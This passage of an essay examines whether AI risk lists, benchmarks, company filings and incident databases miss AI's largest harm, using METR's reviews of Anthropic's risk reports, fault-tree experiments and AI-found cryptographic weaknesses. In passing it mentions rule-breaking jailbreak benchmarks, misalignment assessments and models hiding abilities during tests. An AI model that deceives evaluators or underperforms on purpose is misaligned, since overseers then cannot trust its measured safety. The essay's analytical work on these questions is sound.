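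Katzman and colleagues point out that a forecast will look wrong if developers prevent the harm it warned of, so an unfulfilled warning about AI is not always a false alarm. They would rather judge developers on how they searched for harms and what they did about the results. This standard is fair to developers, but a well-run search can still miss the largest harm.

Past experience can narrow a search too. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains seemed to think they should prepare only for losses up to those of the worst recent flood. Carpenter and colleagues call this the Lucretius problem, a term from the writer Nassim Taleb. In AI, it could lead researchers to write many variations on the incidents they have already seen.

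The tests that developers run show a strong preference for known problems. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standard tests that let researchers compare models. They sorted them by how well people already understood the risk being tested:

| Type of risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | Fixed prompts that try to get a model to break its rules | 170 |
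| Known but poorly understood | Automated searches for new ways to make a model break its rules | 33 |
| Documented elsewhere but neglected in safety testing | Models failing on data unlike their training data | 5 |
| Unforeseen | Unexpected behaviour when several models interact | 2 |

Of the benchmarks in the review, 81% tested familiar risks and about 1% looked for unforeseen ones. These figures somewhat exaggerate the neglect of unforeseen risks, because the review did not count other ways of finding them, such as letting people experiment freely with a model or studying how customers use it. Those methods may work better, since a benchmark needs a fixed task and a way of scoring it, which makes it poorly suited to finding something nobody has described. But the two exceptions show that open-ended testing is possible. In one, researchers had language models write large numbers of test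 questions, and the answers revealed behaviour that nobody had set out to find.

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) came with a clear statement of the risks they left out. Without one, a developer might take a good score as evidence of general safety. Yu and colleagues found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail results, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. A model could therefore score well by passing nearly every test, even if it failed the few that cover the most severe harms.

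Outside reviewers have a similar problem when a company decides what they will review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that misalignment posed little risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such damage. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report.

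METR has also examined whether AI might speed up AI research to a dangerous degree. In May 2026 it judged that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion on this, and it expected the company to revise the public version (METR, 2026). By November METR had far more access to internal information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

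These reviews are evidence that even well-funded experts find some listed harms very hard to measure, so some of those harms could easily be underrated. Because misalignment and automated research are on nearly everyone's list of AI harms, the reviews are not evidence that AI's dominant harm is unlisted. METR was also checking arguments that Anthropic had already written, so its reviewers had less reason to look for dangers the company had never considered.

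One cause of failure in the history of leaded petrol was that the makers paid for the research, and Anthropic also had some control over these reviews. It had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although the review was published without redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. This is much better than the arrangement in the 1920s, but it leaves outsiders unable to check much of the reasoning.

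### Why a long list can feel complete

Even researchers who know that their list has gaps may not allow enough for them. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published an experiment in which they gave American college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. A fault tree is a diagram that divides the ways something can go wrong into branches. The full tree had six main branches, for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief such as vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

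Two other groups saw trees with three of the main branches missing. The experimenters told everyone that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". If the students had noticed what was missing, they would have moved all the failures from the missing branches into "other", but they moved only a small part. The experimenters then repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

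| Group | Missing branches | Share of failures in the missing branches | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | – | – | 8% |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 53% | 61% | 23% |
| 13 mechanics | None | – | – | 6% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 38% | 44% | 22% |

The students in the second row put about a sixth of the missing failures into "other" and spread the rest over the branches they could see. Their figure for the battery, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. In a further study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore distort the shares and make the total risk seem smaller.

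Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics accounted for about two fifths of the missing failures, against a sixth for the students who saw the same shortened tree. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. But the groups of mechanics were very small, and the "correct" figures are estimates from people who saw the full tree, which nobody checked against records of real breakdowns.

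The students' answers might have been sensible, because people generally assume that whoever draws a diagram has included the main causes. A small "other" branch could therefore reflect trust in the designer. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested this explanation against two others. One was availability, the tendency to judge something likely when examples come easily to mind. The other was ambiguity, which arises when a cause could belong to more than one branch. If the ignition branch is missing, for instance, someone might put a faulty connection under "battery".

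Russo and Kolzow changed the story that came with the tree to make it more or less believable. They also had people think of their own causes and sort causes into branches, to measure availability and ambiguity separately. Availability explained much of the error, and ambiguity added to it when the causes or branches were unclear. Trust in the tree explained none of it, even though people had definite ideas about what a believable tree should look like.

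The main problem is that people don't think of what they can't see, so they need help producing missing items. A clear warning that the list was incomplete might have been enough if the problem had been trust. The need for help supports Carpenter and colleagues' emphasis on writing scenarios, because a specific story puts a new cause in front of the reader. It also suggests breaking a vague heading such as "other misuse" into examples before asking how likely it is.

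A car has a modest number of parts, and mechanics see breakdowns every day. AI researchers have to estimate what is missing from a list of harms that mostly haven't happened, so they may well do worse. One advantage they have over the students is time to discuss the list with people who disagree.

How much to raise an expert's estimate of unlisted harms depends on how much the list leaves out, which is unknown. The mechanics in the experiment put 22% under "other" when it should have been 44%, but that ratio doesn't justify doubling a 10% chance of an unlisted dominant harm to 20%. If the list has no important gaps, even 10% is too high. The experiment does show that a low figure for "other" is weak evidence of a complete list, because students gave it 8% when they saw the full tree and only 14% when nearly two fifths of the causes were missing.

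A better method would be to ask experts to write down the harms they fear most before they see the list, then check how many are on it. Experts who have just read 1,725 documented risks might give "something else" a low probability even if the list were missing a third of the harms that mattered.

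## Whether AI's breadth and speed widen the gap

Researchers could document 1,725 AI risks partly because people can use AI for almost anything, whereas a fuel additive has one use. AI also changes faster than most past technologies, reaches people sooner and can produce knowledge that makes new harms possible. For each of these reasons, a miss rate based on past technologies could be too low for AI.

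### More uses than anyone can check

Suppose an AI model has 10 capabilities, such as writing code or imitating a voice. People might use each one in 50 settings, such as a bank or a hospital, and there might be 20 kinds of user, from schoolchildren to criminals. That makes 10 × 50 × 20 = 10,000 combinations. At 15 minutes each, one person would need 2,500 hours to check them, well over a year of full-time work. An eleventh capability would add 1,000 combinations.

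Wisakanto and colleagues note that risks often come from unexpected interactions between two or more capabilities. Ten capabilities form 45 pairs, which give another 45,000 combinations across the same settings and users.

Most of these combinations are harmless, and many lead to the same harm, so analysts group them. With 24 headings, each covers more than 400 of the 10,000 combinations on average. But a heading such as "fraud" covers both a criminal who imitates a grandchild's voice to get money from a pensioner and a supplier who fakes inspection records for aircraft parts. A bank could stop some of the voice scams by delaying large transfers, but that would not stop the faked records, which could lead to deaths. An expert who pictures only the voice scam will misjudge how bad "fraud" could be.

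Carpenter and colleagues similarly argue that each category of catastrophe may have its own pattern of losses, with an unknown average and unknown extremes. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that many documented risks don't fit neatly into one category because, for example, misuse can lead to misalignment, or social pressures can make a technical failure worse.

AI's breadth widens the gap only if possible harms multiply faster than people can list the important ones. If listed and unlisted harms are equally likely to be severe, the chance that the largest harm is unlisted equals the unlisted share of all harms. If researchers can list 500 harms, that chance is 50% for a technology with 1,000 possible harms and 95% for one with 10,000. But if AI attracts ten times as many researchers and they list 5,000 of the 10,000, the chance is 50% again. It should be lower still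 if researchers look hardest for the severe harms.

### New models and old lists

A drug stays the same molecule after its trials, but AI companies keep replacing their models, so a list of harms written for one model may not fit the next. If a list covers 90% of the ways current models could do harm, and each new model adds 10% to the number of ways, the list would cover only 56% after five new models unless someone updated it.

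Even the same model can become more capable. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. Other researchers then gave it better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt.

Probabilistic risk assessment is harder to apply to AI than to a power grid, whose reliability an engineer can estimate from the failure rates of its generators and transformers. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that an AI system has no such separable parts and may fail in ways no one anticipated, so its probability of failure changes over time.

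Regular updates would solve much of this problem if forecasters could see new capabilities coming, but they have often underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best score was 50.3%. They had expected AI to reach about that level in 2025.

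*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports a similar error. In 2022, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that by September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

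Forecasters don't always underestimate progress. Steinhardt's group expected image-recognition systems to become resistant to deliberate tampering faster than they did. This is hardly reassuring, because the group underestimated progress in AI's abilities and overestimated progress on a safeguard. But the overestimate concerned only one safeguard over one year.

A more important limit on this evidence is that a forecaster who gives an event a 2.3% chance has already thought of it. These errors show that people underrate what AI will soon be able to do, so they are good evidence that people also underrate the listed harms from those abilities. They are much weaker evidence that the dominant harm is missing from every list.

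Barnett and Thiergart describe how a harm could be missed altogether. AI learns from different data than people do, so it may be good at things nobody would think to test. Their example is a language model also trained on genetic data, which might spot biological threats that human experts had overlooked. The idea is plausible, but we can't judge from a hypothetical example how often this will happen.

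### How fast people are exposed

Suppose a technology starts with a million users and causes a harm that appears five years after a person begins using it. When the first cases appear, the technology will have two million users if the number doubles every five years, and 32 million if it doubles every year. With yearly doubling, only about 3% of those users will have used it long enough for the harm to appear. Fast adoption therefore makes an unlisted harm more likely to become the dominant one.

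Fast adoption reveals rare harms sooner if they take effect quickly. A harm that affects 1 user in 100,000 within days will probably show up by the time 300,000 people have used the technology, and a popular AI product can reach that many people very quickly. Fast adoption is therefore mainly a problem when harms develop slowly, as with a gradual loss of skill.

We can compare AI with earlier technologies by the share of Americans using each one a few years after it first went on sale to the public. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports this share for computers, the internet and generative AI, which produces text or images. For electricity, the nearest equivalent is the share of homes connected, which the US Census Bureau published in *Historical Statistics of the United States*.

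| Technology | Starting point | Years later | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison's first power station in New York, 1882 | 25 | 8% (of homes) |
| Personal computers | The IBM PC, 1981 | 3 | 20% |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 2 | 20% |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 2 | 39% |

On this measure, generative AI spread about twice as fast as the internet, and both spread far faster than electricity. But electricity needed wires in every street, while most people could open ChatGPT on a device they already owned. Bick and colleagues also found that, at work, AI had spread only about as fast as the personal computer.

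In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that counting users exaggerates how fast people are adopting AI. Most of the 39% used it infrequently, so AI use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Buying an expensive computer in the early 1980s also showed much more commitment than trying a chatbot. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before a new technology is much use to them. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, since owners had to rearrange whole buildings around the new motors.

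Recent figures give this view some support. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. Use is rising gradually. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a quarter of American businesses use AI, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do.

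The right measure depends on the harm. If heavy reliance on AI damages people's judgment, Gallup's 16% is closer to the number at risk than its 53%. For some other harms, the victims' own use of AI hardly matters. Someone who has never used a chatbot can lose money to a scammer who does, and scammers can adopt AI without the reorganization a factory would need. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for harms that come from ordinary businesses relying on AI and weakest for harms caused by a few early adopters.

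Speed also affects developers, and the NASA guide gives its highest margin ratios to programmes built in a hurry. Slow adoption of AI doesn't show that companies are developing it slowly.

### Knowledge that opens a new route to harm

AI can also contribute to harm through what it helps people discover. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government and are keeping their methods secret. They did not name the algorithms, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

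Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already confirmed the discovery. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

This is a way harm could happen, but it has no known victims so far. It is still a useful test of the lists, because we can check who had named it beforehand.

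Broad lists had an entry that covers a failure of encryption. Saeri and colleagues' 24 risks included "weapons and cyberattacks", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, has a section on cyberattacks. But a bank could not learn from either heading that the mathematics behind its encryption might fail.

In an undated forum post made on their behalf, a user called PrimalShadow asks how an AI that proves theorems could be dangerous, and suggests that people might use it to "break cryptography". By the summer of 2026, there was also evidence for this concern. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the company's Mythos model spent 60 hours on HAWK, a proposed encryption-related standard that experts had reviewed for two years, and found an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys, though no working system was at risk. The OECD's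 *AI System 'Mythos' Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Encryption Standards, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, identified a credible risk that future AI systems could break or weaken important encryption.

An AI Frontiers article described the danger in detail in September, three months before the announcement. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets over the internet, depends on a few mathematical problems that people assume are hard to solve. Checking whether an attack works is easy, so companies can train AI to find attacks much as they train it to do mathematics. The article also predicted that such discoveries would probably stay secret.

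One expert review had considered the route and dismissed it. In March 2026, Mothukuri and Parizi wrote in *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* that language models "fail comprehensively" at attacking encryption algorithms. They thought this was a basic limit of the technology that larger models would not overcome. Their main evidence was a test in which 18 models, including some from 2024, tried to decipher encrypted messages. The best solved 45% of the problems, but none could decipher properly implemented modern encryption. Deciphering a message is very different from doing the mathematics that reveals a weakness in the algorithm, so the test didn't measure the skill at which AI was improving so quickly.

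People had therefore already thought of the route, and "underrated" describes Mothukuri and Parizi's review well. Someone using only the broad lists could count the route as listed or unlisted, depending on how close a match they require. The possible harms, such as theft and spying, are old and appear on almost every list, but many lists left out this new way of causing them. Leaving out a route makes the estimated risk too low even if every harm is listed, so the case is better evidence about the size of the total risk than about whether the dominant harm is unlisted.

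As with NASA's photographs of the orbiter, a defence against one danger can also help with another. In 1994 the computer scientist Peter Shor showed that a powerful enough quantum computer could break the most common public-key encryption. Cryptographers began designing replacements, which the US government has since made into standards. Anthropic and OpenAI say their discoveries do not affect these standards, which rely on different mathematics. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. People installed it to guard against quantum computers, but it should also help against an AI that is good at mathematics.

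This protection is incomplete. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that US federal agencies have until 2030 to finish switching to the new encryption. AI has also raised doubts about the replacements. In separate research, Anthropic described a theoretical attack on the kind of mathematics used in two of the new standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that the attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far beyond anyone's reach. The group recommended continuing the switch, but designing systems so that people can replace an algorithm quickly if it fails.

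Mothukuri and Parizi recommended the same flexibility, even though they were wrong about what AI could do. A flexible system protects against many causes of failure because its owners can prepare without knowing which algorithm will fail or who will break it. They still need to know that encryption is worth protecting, so this kind of preparation won't help if the dominant harm affects something nobody has thought to defend.

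Cryptography may be only one of many fields where AI makes dangerous discoveries. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people should prepare for a wide range of developments from very capable AI, as well as for AI that pursues the wrong goals. If AI invents many new technologies, each will need its own risk list, and it will be harder to decide which harms to attribute to AI. Suppose an AI designs a refrigerant that is found decades later to damage the atmosphere. One analyst might call that AI's dominant harm, while another might attribute it to the refrigerant. Whoever sets the prior should decide in advance how to count such cases, because counting everything AI helps to invent makes an unlisted dominant harm much more likely.

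### Electricity and computers were broad too

Someone who thinks history is a fair guide can reply that AI is not the first technology with countless uses. Economists call electricity and computers *general-purpose technologies*. In *General purpose technologies 'Engines of growth'?* (1995), Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg say that such technologies spread through much of the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. That description already covers breadth, change and much of discovery. If the historical miss rate comes from technologies like these, raising the rate for AI because AI is broad would count breadth twice.

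Electricity is a past example of a technology whose breadth made its harms harder to foresee. Its early critics worried about shocks and fires, but air pollution from coal-fired power stations has since killed far more people, and those stations are also a major cause of climate change. People in 1882 knew that coal smoke was unhealthy, but they could hardly have foreseen how much coal the world would burn once electricity had thousands of uses. In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that carbon dioxide from burning coal would warm the planet, and he expected people to benefit. Electricity's harms could count as either underrated or unconceived, depending on how closely a warning must match the harm.

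Whether a particular miss rate includes breadth depends on what the coder counted. A sample of household products would include refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and televisions, each of which is a single use of electricity. The miss rate for such products says little about a technology with thousands of uses. Suppose five of the 20 technologies in the earlier hypothetical sample were general-purpose technologies and accounted for two of the four misses:

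| Type of technology | Number | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Narrower | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| All | 20 | 4 | 20% |

An analyst who starts from 13% should probably add something for breadth, but one who starts from 40% should not. The 40% comes from two misses in five cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 85%. There aren't many more cases to add. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar count only 24 general-purpose technologies in history, beginning with the domestication of plants. For most of them, nobody left a written forecast of the harms.

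AI's role in discovery also has precedents. Computers have helped people break codes since the Second World War, when British codebreakers built Colossus, one of the first electronic computers, to help them read German messages. But the codebreakers worked out the method themselves and used Colossus to carry it out, whereas Mythos found a better attack on HAWK than experts had managed in two years of review. Earlier technologies made researchers more productive but did not do this much of the research.

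AI's own research is therefore a better reason than its breadth to raise a miss rate that already includes electricity and computers. Fast adoption is another reason, at least for slow harms and for harms that don't depend on businesses changing how they work. Neither reason has a measured multiplier. The cryptography case is a reason not to choose a large one, because several people had named the route before the announcement and part of the defence was already in place.

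## Checking the lists against AI harms so far

Public databases record thousands of incidents in which AI systems caused harm, and anyone can check whether earlier lists included those harms. This evidence is about AI itself, so using it doesn't require deciding which older technologies resemble AI. But the record is short and depends on what journalists report.

### How to run the check

The checker starts with a list of AI risks as it stood on a chosen date. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which collects published AI risks, is a good candidate because its maintainers have released dated versions since August 2024. The checker then gathers incidents that began after the chosen date and decides whether the list contains each harm. A second person judges the same incidents without seeing the checker's answers. Both need a written rule for how closely an entry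 must match a harm, or they will count vague entries as predictions in hindsight.

It is better to date a harm from when it began than from when it entered a database. A company that added a warning between those dates would otherwise seem to have foreseen the harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with company filings. Where both dates were known, the database entry came a median of 117 days after the harm began. Using database dates instead of start dates changed 106 of 1,036 incidents from unlisted to listed.

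The second coder shows how much depends on judgment, but a simple count of agreements can mislead. If each coder marks 90% of incidents as listed, they will agree on 82% of them by chance. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of incidents on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Coders who agree on 91% of incidents in this example have a kappa of only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

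In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two people independently code AI incidents involving children. On a sample of 150 incidents, the coders' agreement on the category of harm was 0.73 on a measure similar to kappa, which is high enough only for tentative conclusions. Coders who disagree about what kind of harm occurred will often disagree about whether a list included it.

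### What developers and companies had listed

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, studied model cards, the documents developers publish to describe their AI models. They collected about 461,000 cards from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. The remaining sections contained 37,401 mentions of risks, including repeats.

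Rao and colleagues used a language model to sort these mentions into the repository's seven broad areas. They did the same for 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, and compared both with the 967 researchers' risks then in the repository. Developers wrote mostly about bias and offensive content (44% of mentions) and technical failures (37%), which made up 27% and 24% of incidents. The other areas were:

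| Area | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control over decisions | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues call malicious use and misinformation blind spots, but developers and researchers had both listed them, so "underrated" is a better word. Even that is uncertain, because these percentages measure how often each harm was listed. A researcher who lists fraud once and unemployment once isn't predicting equal amounts of each. Many of the incidents also predate the developers' cards, so the comparison doesn't test whether anyone listed a harm before it happened.

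Allmendinger and colleagues came much closer to the check described above. Companies that sell shares to the American public must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including the risks that a reasonable investor would want to know. The researchers gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three databases, of which 1,901 involved a company with filings before and after the incident. For each of these, they looked for the kind of risk involved in the filings in force when the incident began and in the next filing. They used language models for the labeling, and the main model's agreement with a human on a sample of 100 incidents was high (kappa of 0.92).

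| When the company listed that kind of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 845 | 44% |
| Only after | 99 | 5% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50% |

The companies had therefore not listed the risk beforehand in 55% of cases. The filings show what managers and lawyers chose to tell investors, so using 55% as the miss rate for AI would be a mistake. The companies had listed the relevant risk for 62% of system failures, such as crashes and wrong answers, but for only 1% of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentrated power. People have discussed AI disinformation for years, so the companies probably left it out because it seldom costs them money.

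How much a company listed also varied with its business. Tesla had warned of the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, since crashes involving driver-assistance software are an obvious danger to a carmaker. Amazon had done so before 8 of its 150 incidents, or 5%.

Neither study could have found a harm missing from the repository's list, because Allmendinger and colleagues assigned each incident to one of its 24 kinds of risk and Rao and colleagues used its seven areas. A real test of the repository would need coders who could answer "none of these" and a list frozen before the incidents began.

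### How close a match has to be

Allmendinger and colleagues repeated their comparison with broader categories and used two language models to check a sample of the matches closely. Of 94 incidents that counted as listed before and after, one model classified the company's warning as describing the same harm from the same kind of system in 46 cases, as only general in 43, and as not fitting at all in five. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed", for instance, counted as a warning that its Bing chatbot would make things up.

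If that sample is typical, the share of the 1,901 incidents that companies had listed ranges from about a fifth to almost three quarters:

| Rule for a match | Listed before and after |
|---|---|
| Same harm from the same kind of system | About 22% |
| Same one of 24 kinds | 44% |
| Same one of seven areas | 52% |
| Any harm from AI | 71% |

The repository's own headings have a similar problem. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The heading "Lack of capability or robustness" covers this case, along with almost any other mistake a machine can make. A principal who read it would not learn to have someone check the image before the police arrived.

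Some harms are listed under unexpected headings. In 2023 pupils in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes. Slattery and colleagues mention sexual imagery in the description of "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", so a coder who reads only the headings might well miss this and mark the case as unlisted.

### When new entries arrive

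The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives its approximate growth:

| Version | Published lists added | Risks added |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 770 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 300 |
| April 2025 | 9 | 600 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 200 |

Adding 31 more lists and roughly a thousand more risks to the first version produced only one new kind of risk, from AI agents interacting with each other. This could mean that researchers have found nearly all the kinds of AI risk, that the headings are broad enough to fit any new risk, or that people who write new lists have read the old ones. A useful test would be to take 50 of the newest risks and ask whether someone using the August 2024 version would have prepared for them.

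Some additions clearly came after harm had occurred. Two of the nine lists added in December 2025 were built from recorded incidents, one from 499 and the other from 135. Jiao and colleagues began with general categories but found that these missed important aspects of some harms to children, so they added more specific types, including sexualisation, compulsive use and emotional dependency.

It is harder to tell whether the repository added its new kind of risk, multi-agent risk, before or after harm occurred. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on how AI agents might clash, collude or fail to coordinate, draws on both real events and experiments. Simpler programs had already done damage by reacting to one another. In May 2010 automated trading helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off American share prices within minutes, though most of the value soon returned. The entry is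 early if the worst multi-agent harm is still to come, but nobody yet knows whether it is.

Fraud is a clearer case of foresight. In February 2018 Miles Brundage and colleagues warned in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that criminals could use synthetic speech to impersonate people. About a year later, criminals apparently used a cloned voice to persuade the head of a British energy company to send them €220,000.

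AI developers keep much shorter lists in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test for. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models acting on their own. In April 2025 the company stopped tracking persuasion in the framework and gave AI self-improvement its own category. It also named dangers for further research, such as models hiding their abilities during tests. Google DeepMind added deceptive AI to its framework in February 2025 and harmful manipulation that September.

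Researchers had seen deception in experiments by then, but there was no known disaster, so these additions came before the severe harms the frameworks are meant to prevent. Companies can also remove entries, as OpenAI did with persuasion. If persuasion later did great damage, it would be a listed harm under the 2023 framework but not the 2025 one.

The lists in company filings grew differently. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 cases in which a company began listing a kind of AI risk, 94% of them in 2023 or later. Only 6% came within a year of an incident of that kind at the same company. Incidents at other companies preceded 98% of the additions, but such incidents were so common that we can infer little from this about what prompted the additions. The timing suggests that companies were mostly reacting to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers already knew about the kinds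 of risk they added.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind

Incident records can also help to estimate how often something new will turn up. Suppose a researcher sorts 200 incidents by kind and finds six that are the only ones of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next incident will be of a new kind as

P(new) ≈ f₁ / N = 6 / 200 = 3%,

where f₁ is the number of incidents that are alone in their kind and N is the total. I. J. Good, who gave the early warning about machines that design better machines, published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

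The method works because it amounts to treating each of the 200 incidents in turn as the last to arrive, and checking whether its kind appears among the other 199. Six incidents are the only ones of their kind, so the last arrival would have been a surprise 6 times in 200, or 3%. Because six is a small count, anything from about 1% to 6% is plausible.

The estimate assumes that the next incident will come from the same mix of kinds as the last 200, which is doubtful for a technology that changes this fast. It also depends on how finely the researcher divides the kinds. With seven broad areas, the estimate is probably zero, because no incident is likely to be the only one in its area, but it rises to 100% if the categories are detailed enough to put each of the 200 incidents in its own.

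A kind of harm that is new to the incident record may have been on risk lists for years. For example, a pandemic caused by a virus that someone weaponized with AI's help would be the first incident of its kind, but the repository already lists the use of AI to develop biological weapons. The estimate therefore covers kinds of harm that are new to the record, and someone would still have to check how many of them were missing from the lists.

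Even a correct 3% says little about where most of the harm will come from, because it counts every incident equally. If new kinds make up a share *p* of incidents and are *s* times as severe as the others on average, their share of all harm is

ps / (ps + 1 − p).

With *p* at 3% and *s* at 100, that is 3 / 3.97, or about 76%. New kinds account for 24% of the harm if they are only ten times as severe, half at about 32 times, and 97% at 1,000 times. We can't tell from the 200 incidents which value of *s* is right, because they include no examples of the kinds that have yet to appear.

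Even if new kinds of harm account for 76% of the expected harm, the chance that the dominant harm will be new could be much higher or lower than 76%. About 30 of the next 1,000 incidents would belong to kinds absent from the original 200. If each of those 30 were 100 times as severe as usual, the worst incident would almost certainly be among them. But the average severity would be the same if each were usually minor and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a million times as severe as usual. There would then be only about a 0.3% chance that any of the 30 would be the catastrophe, and the dominant harm would very probably be of an old kind.

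### What the databases leave out

Most harm from AI never reaches an incident database, according to a note on slides published by NIST, the American standards agency. The databases also follow different rules. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that some definitions of an incident include harm that could have happened but didn't, while others exclude it.

The mix of harms changes with the source. Malicious use made up 22% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues studied, but 43% of the 9,001 that Allmendinger and colleagues gathered. Cyberattacks and weapons accounted for 18% of incidents in *RiskNet* (2026), a large collection drawn from news reports, and fraud accounted for another 12%. The collections cover different years, so some of the difference may reflect real changes in the harms. The choice of which incidents to study can also distort the mix. Only 8% of the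 1,901 incidents matched to company filings involved malicious use, because reports of scams and fake videos often don't name the company behind the AI system.

News reports favour events that happen suddenly and have an obvious victim. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker of the AI Incident Database, tools that generate images, voices or video account for around half of reported incidents, and fraud's share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Fraud is probably increasing, but a fake video of a politician also makes an easy news story. A hiring system that is slightly unfair to a million applicants may harm more people without producing any incident reports, because no applicant can see the pattern.

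Incident counts are also an unreliable guide to how much harm AI does. Williams and Scurrell (2026) report in *The Watchtower Imperative* that one widely used annual count rose from 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025. They consider such figures severe underestimates. More reporters now cover AI, so an unknown share of the rise may come from better reporting.

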